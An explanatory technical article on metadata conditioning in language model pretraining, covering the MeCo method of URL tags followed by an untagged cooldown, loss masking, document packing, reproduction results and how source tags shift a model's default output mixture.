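# Metadata conditioning with an untagged cooldown in language model pretraining

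## Web pretraining and the missing source of each document

Ordinary pretraining gives a language model the words of a web page without any record of the page they came from. Metadata conditioning puts a tag in front of each document, a short string that gives its web address, topic, quality score or some other fact about it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton University (2025) combined tags with a cooldown, a final stretch of training on untagged documents, so that the finished model also works without tags. They called the combination MeCo, for "Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown".

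### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units into which developers cut text: whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries or more. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given all the tokens before it:

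$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of a model's training. The developer runs a very large body of text through the network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the training loss. This loss is the sum of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over all tokens, where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the network gives the token at position $i$ based on the tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of 0.01. The text needs no labels because it already contains the correct next token at every position.

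Researchers often report a language model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token on held-out text (text the model never saw in training). Lower perplexity is better. Gao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 13.2 for their ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens.

Most pretraining text comes from the web. FineWeb, a public corpus of cleaned English web pages, holds more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company StepFun trained its model of that name on 17.2 trillion tokens.

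Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce four more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, usually by training it further on worked examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. StepFun's worked examples came to 7.23 billion tokens, about 0.04% of what the company used in pretraining. Gao and colleagues tested only base models, so their scores do not describe chat assistants. They list the interaction between tags and post-training among the things they did not study.

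### Scoring a base model

Base models follow instructions poorly, so researchers test them mainly with multiple-choice questions, which give a usable signal even for a small model early in training. MeCo's tests follow the standard procedure that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) set out in *OLMES*. One of their grade-school sample questions is what material makes up most of Earth's core, and the choices are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

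A tester can put this question to a model in two formats. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the tester checks whether the model gives the letter B the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the options. The tester puts each candidate after the word "Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model gives them, correcting for length because a longer answer's probability is the product of more terms and so comes out smaller. The cloze format is closer to plain next-token prediction, and smaller base models need it. Under OLMES, the tester runs both formats and keeps the better score.

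These choices can change a score by more than the differences that researchers want to measure. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found that Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on one public leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's own documentation. Both tests used 25 worked examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used the lettered one. A benchmark score is therefore of little use except for comparison with other scores from the same setup, which is how Gao and colleagues use theirs.

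Scores also depend on the worked examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A five-shot prompt puts five solved questions first, which show the model the task and its format, since it has no other way of receiving instructions. Gu and colleagues picked the five by hand for each benchmark and balanced the answers to avoid, say, four As and one B. Using more than five examples rarely changes the score much. Gao and colleagues report five-shot results by default, but use zero-shot prompts in one steering experiment to make the effect of a supplied URL easier to see.

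Their main score is the plain average over ten benchmarks, nine from OLMES plus TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model averages 55.7%, but its scores vary widely. It gets 36.1% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and 74.3% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense with two options per question. Guessing would yield 25% on MMLU and 50% on PIQA. These are weak models, and a one-point gain in the average can come from almost any of the ten benchmarks.

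Gao and colleagues found that perplexity, which measures exactly what pretraining optimises, did not track benchmark scores. An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.9, and a MeCo model trained on 160 billion reached 13.3, yet both averaged 56.7% on the benchmarks. The comparison covers only four models, all within 0.4 of each other in perplexity, so it is weak evidence about correlation in general, though they point to three earlier studies that reached a similar view. Almost all the evidence that tags help a model concerns benchmark scores, and perplexity alone would have shown no benefit in this experiment.

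### Four documents about Tim Cook

Gao and colleagues introduce the problem with four web pages about Tim Cook, whom they describe as Apple's chief executive: a meme with the line "Tim doesn't cook anymore", a biography that gives his position at Apple, an interview, and a financial report. A person would immediately take the meme as a joke and the financial report as a source of figures. In ordinary pretraining, the model receives all four as strings of tokens that count alike in the loss, with no indication of what kind of document each one is. Gao and colleagues argue that the model therefore loses context that would help it make sense of the text, and that it may not reliably produce the right register later, when a user wants a joke or a fact.

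A model can infer much about a document's origin from its wording, because doing so improves its predictions. A financial report, for example, is recognizable after a sentence or two. Inferring the origin is hardest at the start of a document, where there is no wording yet to go on, and in short or plain texts that could have come from anywhere. The web contains many such texts. In DCLM, the main corpus that Gao and colleagues used, English Wikipedia is the most common source but supplies only 0.256% of the documents. Urban Dictionary, where users submit definitions of slang, supplies 0.149%, a fan fiction site supplies almost the same share, and the *New York Times* supplies 0.075%.

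The source of a web document is usually easy to find. Most pretraining corpora derive from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. Common Crawl's *Get Started* describes the archive as free, with several billion pages and up to hundreds of terabytes of data. The archive also publishes files of extracted plain text. According to Common Crawl's documentation, each record in those files begins with a short header containing the page's URL, the capture date and the length of the text. C4, a cleaned subset of Common Crawl, includes URLs as metadata, according to *Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts* (2024). Developers usually have the URL alongside the text but drop it before training. Keeping it requires no extra model, whereas adding a quality score or a topic label requires running one over every document.

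MeCo restores each document's missing source by putting a tag with its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses documents without tags, so that the trained model works with or without a tag before the prompt.

Researchers hope to use this procedure for three purposes. The first is to reduce the amount of training data needed. In MeCo's main result, a 1.6-billion-parameter model needed a third less text than an ordinary model to reach the same benchmark average. The second is to steer outputs by prompting the model with the address of a site whose style or content the user wants. The third is to separate good sources from bad ones, so that a model can learn from an unreliable page without giving its claims the same weight as an encyclopedia's. This third goal is the most demanding because a domain name identifies where a text came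 from but not whether it is true, so the model has to learn which sources are reliable from the training text itself or from labels that somebody adds.

### From control codes to MeCo

The idea of marking text with its source goes back at least to 2019, when Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, released a model with 1.63 billion parameters from the research arm of the software company Salesforce. They wanted control over what a language model writes. At the time a user could only offer an opening phrase and hope that the model would continue it in the intended vein. Keskar and colleagues put a control code in front of each training sequence, usually the name of its source: Wikipedia, Books, Reviews, or a code for an individual Reddit forum. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* counts more than 50 such codes. In the formula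 for the probability of a document, the code $c$ enters every factor:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The change matters most for the first token, which an ordinary model must predict without any preceding text and CTRL predicts from the code.

Keskar and colleagues printed samples that show the effect clearly. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a screaming woman and a weeping spider under the code Horror, and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the code Reviews. For one part of the training data, a large collection of linked web pages, they used each page's full URL as the code, and then tried URLs that did not exist. Given an invented CNN URL about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote a story about Bush and Blair when the date in the URL was 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was 2014, and Trump and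 May when it was 2018. Their evidence consists of samples like these, which illustrate control well but don't measure how often it succeeds.

CTRL could also be used in reverse, to estimate the source of a text. The model assigns a probability to a text under each control code, so a researcher can rank the codes by how probable each makes the text. A complaint about a landlord's lawsuit over unpaid rent was matched to Reddit's legal advice forum. The rankings were sensitive to punctuation, however. With a full stop, "Global warming is a lie" was matched first to a forum for unpopular opinions and then to one for conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top match was a forum for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warned that such a ranking measures association and cannot be used to test whether a statement is true. The same caution applies to expecting source tags to teach a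 model which sources to trust.

Over the next five years, other researchers put different information in the tag. In their survey, Gao and colleagues mention models conditioned on a document's language, its date, and scores from a reward model, a network that rates text by human preferences. They single out a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and unrelated text. Putting a special token in front of the biographies helped the models memorise the facts in them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token let a model recognise a high-quality source, much as a URL might, but they used two synthetic sources and no real URLs.

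Gao and colleagues released MeCo in January 2025 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested tags in conditions close to ordinary pretraining, using three corpora of real web text and models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured whether the models did better on standard benchmarks. They also added the untagged cooldown. CTRL always ran with a code, but Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on tagged text did markedly worse without a tag, which would rule it out for most uses.

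The main MeCo runs used 160 billion tokens, all in English, which is about 1% of what StepFun used for Step 3.5 Flash. Work since then has mostly refined the tag. *Beyond URLs* (2025), for example, splits the URL into its parts to find which of them matter. Step 3.5 Flash is the notable exception in size, with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. StepFun placed a readable string before each pretraining document giving its type, language, domain and source, and cites earlier research as the reason. Its appendix on the tags does not compare the model with one trained without them. Step 3.5 Flash is therefore evidence that a large developer found the idea worth adopting, but measurements of the tags' effect still come from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

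## Attaching URLs and labels to training documents

MeCo changes the text of each document and how the training code adds up the loss, but keeps the network, optimiser and corpus of ordinary pretraining. During the first 90% of training, every document includes a line with its source. The model receives this line as input but is not trained to predict it.

### From web page to training sequence

Gao and colleagues use the English Wikipedia article on Bill Gates as their example. They cut the article's URL down to its domain, en.wikipedia.org, and drop the path that names the article. They then put the domain above the text, with a blank line between:

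```
URL: en.wikipedia.org

[text of the article]
```

For other kinds of labels, the label's name replaces the word "URL". A domain tag is the same for every English Wikipedia article, whereas a full URL differs from page to page and often includes the subject. MeCo worked about equally well with either.

Gao and colleagues used the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 3, which turns the tag and the article into one sequence of tokens. The tag consists of ordinary vocabulary tokens, so a user can later type a tag in front of a prompt, even one whose domain does not exist. The only special tokens mark the beginning and end of each document.

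The training code then packs the documents into sequences of 8,192 tokens and groups about 500 sequences into a batch of 4 million tokens. The parameters change once per batch, so a run of 160 billion tokens takes about 40,000 updates. Roughly the first 36,000 use tagged text.

### Leaving the tag out of the loss

Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_m)$ stand for the tokens of the tag, including the word "URL" and the blank line, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the tokens of the document. If the training code treated the combined text like any other, it would minimise

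$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(c_j \mid c_{<j}) \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})$$

MeCo drops the first sum and keeps the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})$$

In practice, loss masking multiplies the error at each tag position by zero. The tag stays in the input, so the model can still use it to predict every document token through attention, which lets each position use information from earlier ones. Errors on the document therefore still adjust the parameters that process the tag. The model learns what en.wikipedia.org implies about the text that follows, but it is not trained to predict the tag.

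Gao and colleagues mask the tag because training on its tokens slightly hurt benchmark scores in preliminary experiments. They give no figures or explanation, but the harm may have been slight because the tag contributes little to a page's total loss. A model that knew the exact frequency of every domain would give English Wikipedia, the most common one, a probability of 0.00256 at the start of a document, for a loss of about 6. The loss would be nearly 14 for a domain that heads one document in a million. Training cannot reduce the tag's loss below these values, because no earlier text helps predict which page is next. By comparison, their ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model has an average loss of about 2.6 per document token, or about 2,600 for a page of 1,000 tokens. Training on the tag mostly teaches the model how often each site occurs in the corpus, which does not help it answer science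 questions.

Masking the tag also keeps losses comparable between models trained with and without tags, because both are averaged over the same tokens. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) masks the tag so that its reported loss covers only the document, as in ordinary pretraining. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models with about one billion parameters, likewise computes test perplexity only on the content tokens. Its documents are news articles, with a tag giving the URL, country and continent before each article's title and text.

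The rule makes sense only when the tag comes before the text. Some runs in *Beyond URLs* put the tag after the document and include it in the loss. No document tokens follow the tag in these runs, so the model can benefit from it only by learning to predict it.

### Packing documents and limiting attention

Web pages vary in length, but training hardware processes blocks of equal size, so developers pack several documents end to end into one sequence. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues found two packing choices that improved their baseline models. They applied both to every run, so MeCo's reported gain is in addition to the improvement from these choices.

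Gao and colleagues begin every sequence with a new document and discard some text where documents do not fit. The discarded text uses no computation, since the sequence is full without it, but losing it would matter to a developer who is short of data. The simplest packing method instead cuts a page wherever the sequence ends and puts the remainder at the start of the next one. The remainder loses its opening paragraphs, and in tagged training it would lose its tag as well. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes this as the default behaviour of NeMo, a widely used training framework, and adds that the next sequence then also lacks the marker that should open it. Models of the Gemma type, Google's open family, get substantially worse without that marker. The paper's remedy was to split long documents at the ends of sentences, paragraphs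 or sections, and to fill any leftover space with end markers.

Gao and colleagues also block attention between documents, so an article on Bill Gates cannot draw on a recipe that happens to precede it in the same sequence. If eight pages of 1,024 tokens fill one sequence and each position attends to itself and everything before it, the model processes about 33.6 million pairs of positions. Restricting attention to each page reduces this to about 4.2 million. Attention is only one part of the computation, so training time falls by much less. They measured 25% faster training for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

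They then allowed attention across documents again. The ordinary model's ten-benchmark average fell from 55.7% to 55.0%, and the MeCo model's fell from 56.7% to 56.6%. To estimate the noise in these averages, they had continued training one ordinary model from its 90% checkpoint on three separate sets of data, which gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points. By that measure, the ordinary model's drop is larger than the noise, while MeCo's is indistinguishable from no change. The estimate is probably too low for independent runs, because these three shared the first 90% of their training.

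Gao and colleagues suggest that the URL helps the model handle noisy attention across documents. This is plausible, but clearer page boundaries can't be the whole explanation, because begin and end markers already separate the pages for a model trained without URLs.

In the ablation, tags add 1.0 point when attention across documents is blocked and 1.6 points when it is allowed. A developer whose code still allows it might therefore see a larger benefit from tags than the headline gain Gao and colleagues report for MeCo, but could get 0.7 points of that benefit by blocking the attention, which also speeds up training.

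### Special tokens and empty tags

Fan and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne instead enclosed the metadata between two new tokens, one that opens the tag and one that closes it. No web page contains these tokens, so the model can always distinguish a tag from a document that happens to begin with a web address. Their main tag used the full URL rather than the domain. Other runs used a quality score, or a topic and format label.

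Their sequences are 4,096 tokens long, half the length of MeCo's, and a long document may span several of them. Each sequence begins with the document's tag, so every piece is labeled with its source. MeCo avoids unlabeled pieces by discarding text, whereas repeating the tag takes a few extra tokens.

In MeCo, untagged text comes at the end of training. Fan and colleagues instead mix it in evenly, so that throughout training 90% of the corpus has a filled tag and 10% has an empty one, with the opening and closing tokens side by side. When they test the model, they put the same empty tag before each question, unless they want to steer the model. One advantage is that any checkpoint saved during training already works without metadata, whereas a MeCo checkpoint from the middle of training first needs its own stretch of untagged text.

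To test whether a token at the start of every sequence helps regardless of its content, Fan and colleagues trained a control model in which every sequence opened with an empty tag. It averaged 46.7% over nine benchmarks, exactly the score of their ordinary model, both with five worked examples in the prompt and with none. Its training perplexity also followed almost the same course. Any effect of their tags must therefore come from the content. Like their other runs, the control had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value.

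### Tags in released models

*Step 3.5 Flash* describes the readable tags that StepFun used to train a model it released in February 2026. The tags have fields for content type (including code, books, papers and web pages), language, domain and source. "Domain" probably means a subject area rather than a web domain, since source is a separate field.

StepFun trained on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, so the model had to predict the tag as well as the document. It then switched to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}$ and left the tags in place. StepFun made the switch because it hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, and that masking would direct all further training effort to the documents.

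The unmasked phase covered a little over a fifth of pretraining and was about 24 times as long as an entire main MeCo run. Its effect is unclear. The Princeton and EPFL models learned to respond to tags placed before the text without ever having to predict them. StepFun's appendix on the tags includes neither an untagged run nor one that masked the tags from the beginning. StepFun's published architecture ablations concern the design of the attention layers.

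StepFun also seems not to have used an untagged final phase. Its schedule has 14.6 trillion tokens of broad text, then 3 trillion with more code and higher-quality material, then 750 billion of what it calls mid-training, on longer contexts and software tasks. StepFun doesn't mention a point at which the tags stop, either in the schedule or in the appendix on tags. It does use the word "cooldown", but for the stage in which the learning rate falls, a standard part of pretraining. StepFun may have needed MeCo's kind of cooldown less than Gao and colleagues did, because it went on to post-train its model on conversations, which changes how a model responds to a bare prompt. That is a guess, and a developer who wants a usable base model shouldn't rely on it.

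*JT-SAFE-V2*, a model report from May 2026, describes a format close to EPFL's. Its developers put "contextual metadata" before each document, mark the metadata's boundaries with special tokens and exclude it from the loss from the outset. They expect the metadata to inform the model without changing what it learns to write, and they credit the mechanism with more stable and more interpretable output. Both reports put the tag first and eventually mask it, which is useful to know when choosing a format but doesn't show how much the tags helped.

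### What a tag costs

Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that MeCo adds no computational overhead, but in the introduction and conclusion they call the overhead negligible. "Negligible" is accurate, because masking only removes the tag tokens from the loss. The network still has to process them, and they take up space in the sequence that document text could have filled.

The figures below roughly illustrate how much tags add to a document's length. They assume that a domain tag with its template takes 8 tokens, and that an EPFL-style tag with a full URL takes 25, including its opening and closing tokens. The percentages are the tag tokens relative to the document's own tokens.

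| Page | Domain tag, once per document | Full-URL tag, once per 4,096-token sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Short forum post, 200 tokens | 8 tokens (4%) | 25 tokens (12.5%) |
| Ordinary article, 1,000 tokens | 8 tokens (0.8%) | 25 tokens (2.5%) |
| Long report, 5,000 tokens | 8 tokens (0.16%) | 50 tokens (1%) |

The long report needs two tags in the right-hand column because it spans two sequences. Tags take up a larger share of the tokens in short pages, so full URLs would add noticeably to the length of a corpus of forum comments or product reviews.

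If the average page has 1,000 tokens, the 144 billion tokens in the tagged stage of MeCo's main run would include about 1.1 billion tag tokens, or 0.7% of the whole run. Gao and colleagues report that the run took 1,536 hours of computation on Nvidia H100 processors, so the tags would account for about 11 of those hours. The ordinary model needed an extra 80 billion tokens, or 768 hours, to match MeCo's score. In the comparison that MeCo won, they gave both models the same total number of tokens. If that total includes the tags, MeCo trained on slightly less document text than the ordinary model, and if it doesn't, MeCo trained for slightly longer. Either way, the difference hardly affects the claimed saving of a third.

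The calculation assumes that the metadata already exists, as it does for URLs, and this assumption matters more than the length of the tag. When Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a short topic for each document from at most its first 1,024 tokens, the labelling took roughly 1,500 GPU hours. Training the 1.6-billion-parameter model itself took about as long, so they describe the method as impractical. Labelling would be a smaller share of the total compute for a larger model, since labelling a given corpus takes the same compute whatever model later trains on it. The share would be smaller still for a developer like StepFun, which already runs a classifier over the pages it crawls to filter them and balance the categories of site, and so has many labels before pretraining begins.

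## The final training phase without metadata

MeCo ends on untagged documents because a model trained only on tagged text does badly when the tag is missing. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, with a URL before every document, and tested it with prompts that had no URL. It averaged 50.3% over the ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for the model trained without tags.

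Most of that loss comes from two benchmarks. ARC-Challenge fell from 42.7% to 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, fell from 64.8% to 37.2%. Seven other benchmarks fell by between 1.4 and 5.2 points. TruthfulQA rose from 35.2% to 41.0%, but this is hardly an improvement, because at this size a high TruthfulQA score tends to go with a weaker model. The ordinary model scored 39.1% after only 16 billion tokens, then got worse on TruthfulQA while it improved on the other nine benchmarks.

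### Why an untagged prompt fails

In a test prompt, the first worked example comes directly after the start marker, with no metadata tag between them. A model trained only on tagged text has never seen a document that starts this way. The masked loss contains only terms of the form $p(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})$, where $c$ is a real tag, whereas the benchmark depends on $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. The model still returns probabilities for an untagged prompt, but it was never trained to make them accurate.

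Lack of knowledge does not explain the failure well. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of the same set of science exam questions, the fully tagged model scored 72.4%, about what the ordinary model reached after 80 billion tokens. On CommonsenseQA, it scored almost 19 points below what the ordinary model reached after 16 billion. A model that had simply learned less would not lag so unevenly across tests. It is unclear why scores suffered most on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

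The failure should also depend on where the tag is placed. If it comes after the document, the model learns to read documents without a tag before them, as it must at test time. *Beyond URLs*, from EPFL, includes runs of this kind, tested with no prefix. They averaged between 46.7% and 47.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. This fits the explanation, but the runs also left the tag off 10% of the data, so they don't isolate the effect of tag position.

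### Four thousand steps of plain text

The cooldown trains the model on text without metadata, the kind of input it will receive at test time. In the main run by Gao and colleagues, it covers the last 16 billion tokens, or 4,000 updates, and takes about 150 GPU hours.

The cooldown switches the training text from tagged to plain documents and changes nothing else. It starts from the last tagged checkpoint, keeping the model's parameters, the optimiser's state and the position in the learning-rate schedule.

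The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. In these runs it rises in a straight line for the first 5% of training to a peak of 0.003, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. If $t$ is the fraction of training completed, the rate after the warm-up, as a share of its peak, is

$$r(t) = 0.1 + 0.45\left(1 + \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t - 0.05}{0.95}\right)\right)$$

This gives 0.124 at $t = 0.9$ and 0.1 at $t = 1$, so the learning rate stays low and nearly constant during the cooldown, falling from about 12% of its peak to 10%. The cooldown has 10% of the steps but only about 2% of the learning rate summed over the run. Update size also depends on the gradients, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the cooldown makes a modest adjustment to a nearly finished model.

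The optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale each update. At the settings in these runs, gradients from the tagged stage make up less than 1% of either average after 100 steps, so inheriting the optimiser's state probably matters for a smooth changeover but very little after that.

In the runs on DCLM, Gao and colleagues used a separate part of the corpus for the cooldown so that the model did not see any tagged document twice. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a slightly longer cooldown, 10 billion of its 80 billion tokens, because their settings did not save a checkpoint at the 90% mark.

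The cooldown almost entirely fixes the failure. Without a tag, the MeCo model scored 63.8% on CommonsenseQA and 56.7% on average, against 37.2% and 50.3% for the fully tagged model. The ordinary model's average rose by only 0.7 points, from 55.0% to 55.7%, over its own last 16 billion tokens. Since a model normally learns so little from that much extra text, most of the 6.4-point difference must come from the MeCo model learning to use without a tag what it had already learned with one.

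### Length, and the alternative of mixing

Gao and colleagues also tried longer cooldowns, and a version with no separate cooldown that mixed tagged and plain documents in a ratio of 90 to 10 throughout training. All the models below have 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens, and all the scores are for prompts without tags.

| Training text | Average of ten benchmarks | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
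|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 55.7 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| Tags on every document | 50.3 | 28.8 | 37.2 |
| Tags on 90%, plain text mixed in | 56.4 | 43.1 | 63.7 |
| Tags, then a 10% cooldown | 56.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Tags, then a 20% cooldown | 56.8 | 46.0 | 64.2 |
| Tags, then a 30% cooldown | 56.2 | 45.0 | 60.9 |

Every arrangement with some plain text beats ordinary training, and the one with none does much worse. The four successful arrangements differ by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. Gao and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.1 points for a single average, which implies about 0.14 for the difference between two.

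By that standard, cooldowns of 10% and 20% are indistinguishable. The drop at 30% is probably real, though nearly all of it comes from CommonsenseQA and from OpenBookQA, a small set of science questions. Some loss is expected, because a long cooldown leaves less text for the tagged stage, where the benefit comes from. Gao and colleagues chose 10% for simplicity and note that the best length may vary with the model's size, the amount of training and the corpus.

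The evidence that a cooldown beats mixing is weaker. The 0.3-point difference is about twice the noise estimate, but that estimate is probably too low here because the mixed model had to train separately from the first step. Each arrangement also had only one run. Gao and colleagues describe the gains from the cooldown as better and more consistent, but their scores support "more consistent" only weakly, since both models beat ordinary training on seven benchmarks and trail it on three. The clearest difference is on ARC-Easy, where the mixed model scored 72.5% and the MeCo model 75.7%.

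Fan and colleagues at EPFL got the opposite result. With five worked examples in the prompt, their mixed model, which used URLs as tags, averaged 47.8%, while their reproduction of MeCo averaged 46.7%, no better than ordinary training. With no worked examples, the mixed model scored 46.9%, ordinary training 46.7% and MeCo 46.2%. The 1.1-point gap with five examples is larger than the gap at Princeton and harder to attribute to chance. *Beyond URLs* reported the mixed setup again, with an average of 47.7% over three runs.

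Fan and colleagues suggest that their corpus, models or evaluation software might explain the failed reproduction. The learning rate is another candidate. Theirs peaked at 0.0003, a tenth of the rate at Princeton, and ended at 0.00003. If their MeCo run followed the same schedule, its cooldown adapted the model to plain text with far smaller updates. Neither group tested this explanation. The learning rate can't fully explain the failure, because the reproduction had clearly learned to work without tags. It scored 46.3% on CommonsenseQA with five examples, slightly above ordinary training, but did not reproduce the larger gain found at Princeton.

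These results don't show whether a cooldown or mixing works better. Each laboratory found that its chosen method worked better, but ran the other method only once, and the two setups differ in more than the ratio or order of the text.

The practical arguments for mixing tagged and untagged documents throughout training are clearer. Every checkpoint is usable without tags, which can save a lot of computation. To plot MeCo's progress every 16 billion tokens, Gao and colleagues gave each checkpoint a separate cooldown of 16 billion tokens. Eight of these cooldowns were additional to the main run, and they processed 128 billion tokens in total, 80% as many as the run itself. Mixing also suits a developer who may stop early or continue past the planned end. A finished MeCo model that goes back to tagged training will presumably need another cooldown afterwards.

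The cooldown is simpler to add to an existing pipeline because it needs no new tokens and the finished model takes untagged prompts like any other base model. The last updates also come entirely from text in the form users will supply. The developer can run several cooldowns from one tagged checkpoint, each using a tenth of the compute of a full run, and compare them. This is useful for varying the text that shapes the model's untagged behaviour, including for alignment.

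### The average over sources

Default behaviour is what the model does when the prompt carries no tag. A short derivation shows what plain text trains it to do. Let $p(c)$ be the share of the corpus's documents that come from source $c$, and $p(x \mid c)$ the probability that a document from that source has the text $x$. Picking a plain document at random amounts to picking a source according to $p(c)$, picking one of its documents, and throwing the label away. The probability of the text is then

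$$p(x) = \sum_{c} p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

If the model gives text $x$ the probability $q(x)$, its expected loss on a plain document is $-\sum_x p(x) \log q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the mixture of all sources, each weighted by its share of the corpus. This loss is smallest when $q(x) = p(x)$ for every text, so plain documents push the model towards the mixture. Tagged documents instead push it towards $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of the source $c$ named in the tag.

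Ordinary pretraining has the same target, since all its documents are untagged. So do a MeCo cooldown on a random sample of the corpus and training on the untagged 10% of documents in EPFL's runs. Tags change how the model reaches that target. Although the target is a mixture over sources, the network doesn't have to compute it by storing a list of sources and summing over them.

A model that also learns to predict tags could sample from the mixture by starting from only the start marker, writing a tag $c$ with probability $p(c)$, and then writing a document to match. The model in *Step 3.5 Flash* was trained to predict tags early in pretraining, before StepFun masked them. A MeCo model never is, so it has to learn how common each source is from the cooldown.

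In a hypothetical corpus with three sources, a classifier has marked some documents in each source as toxic. Each source's contribution to the overall toxicity rate is its share of the corpus multiplied by its own toxicity rate.

| Source | Share of documents | Toxic documents within the source | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Blogs | 40% | 2% | 0.80% |
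| Abusive forum | 10% | 40% | 4.00% |
| All three, no tag | 100% | | 4.85% |

With no prompt, a model that has learned the mixture exactly writes toxic text 4.85% of the time. The forum supplies a tenth of the documents but more than four fifths of the toxic output. The rate is 0.1% when the text starts with the encyclopedia's tag and 40% when it starts with the forum's tag. A model trained on this corpus without tags would have the same 4.85% rate with no prompt. Tagging the forum's documents during training lets a user avoid text like theirs, but doesn't lower the rate for someone who types no tag.

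Real prompts contain text, and the text is evidence about the source. In an experiment with artificial languages, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, write the probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ as a mixture too. With a finite set of sources it becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c), \qquad p(c \mid x) \propto p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

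A prompt replaces each source's fixed share with the probability of that source given the prompt. Suppose a hostile opening phrase starts 5% of the forum's posts, 0.1% of the blog posts and 0.01% of the encyclopedia's articles. The phrase raises the forum's weight from 10% to 92%. If the rate of toxic documents within each source stays the same, the chance of a toxic continuation rises from 4.85% to about 37%. The untagged model's default is therefore a different mixture for every prompt, provided it can tell from the prompt which sources are likely. Tagged training can make this harder when prompts are short.

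Higuchi and colleagues used artificial languages to directly test the claim that tags don't change the average prediction. They generated sentences from grammars with five levels of rules and two versions of the rules at each level, which gives 32 possible grammars. A tag could name the version used at one, three or all five levels. Half the sentences had tags, and the other half had blank placeholder tokens instead. On sentences with placeholders instead of tags, the test loss 50 tokens in was 0.7479 for a model trained with complete tags and 0.7483 for one trained with none. The loss was much lower when the tags were supplied at test time.

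Similarly, the MeCo model and the ordinary one had almost the same perplexity on web text. But the mixture account doesn't predict MeCo's one-point gain on the benchmarks. Neither model matches the target exactly, and two models with almost the same average loss can make different errors. The account predicts broad tendencies, such as how often a model writes in the style of a forum post, better than it predicts whether a model will get a particular science question right.

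### What the cooldown can and cannot change

The cooldown can make the model work with untagged prompts, and it can also change the mixture weights. MeCo's cooldown uses text from the same corpus as the rest of training, so the mixture weights stay the same. In the three-source example, a developer could leave the forum out of the cooldown. The encyclopedia would then supply five ninths of the text and the blogs four ninths, and the target rate of toxic output would fall from 4.85% to about 0.9%.

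In a real model, the cooldown might not fully change the default. It consists of a few thousand small updates to a model that has already seen a great deal of the forum's text. Hostile openings are also very rare in the remaining documents, so the model gets little practice with them. Given such an opening, it may still continue as the forum would, because it learned from the forum what usually follows. A clean cooldown changes the default most for prompts that resemble the clean text.

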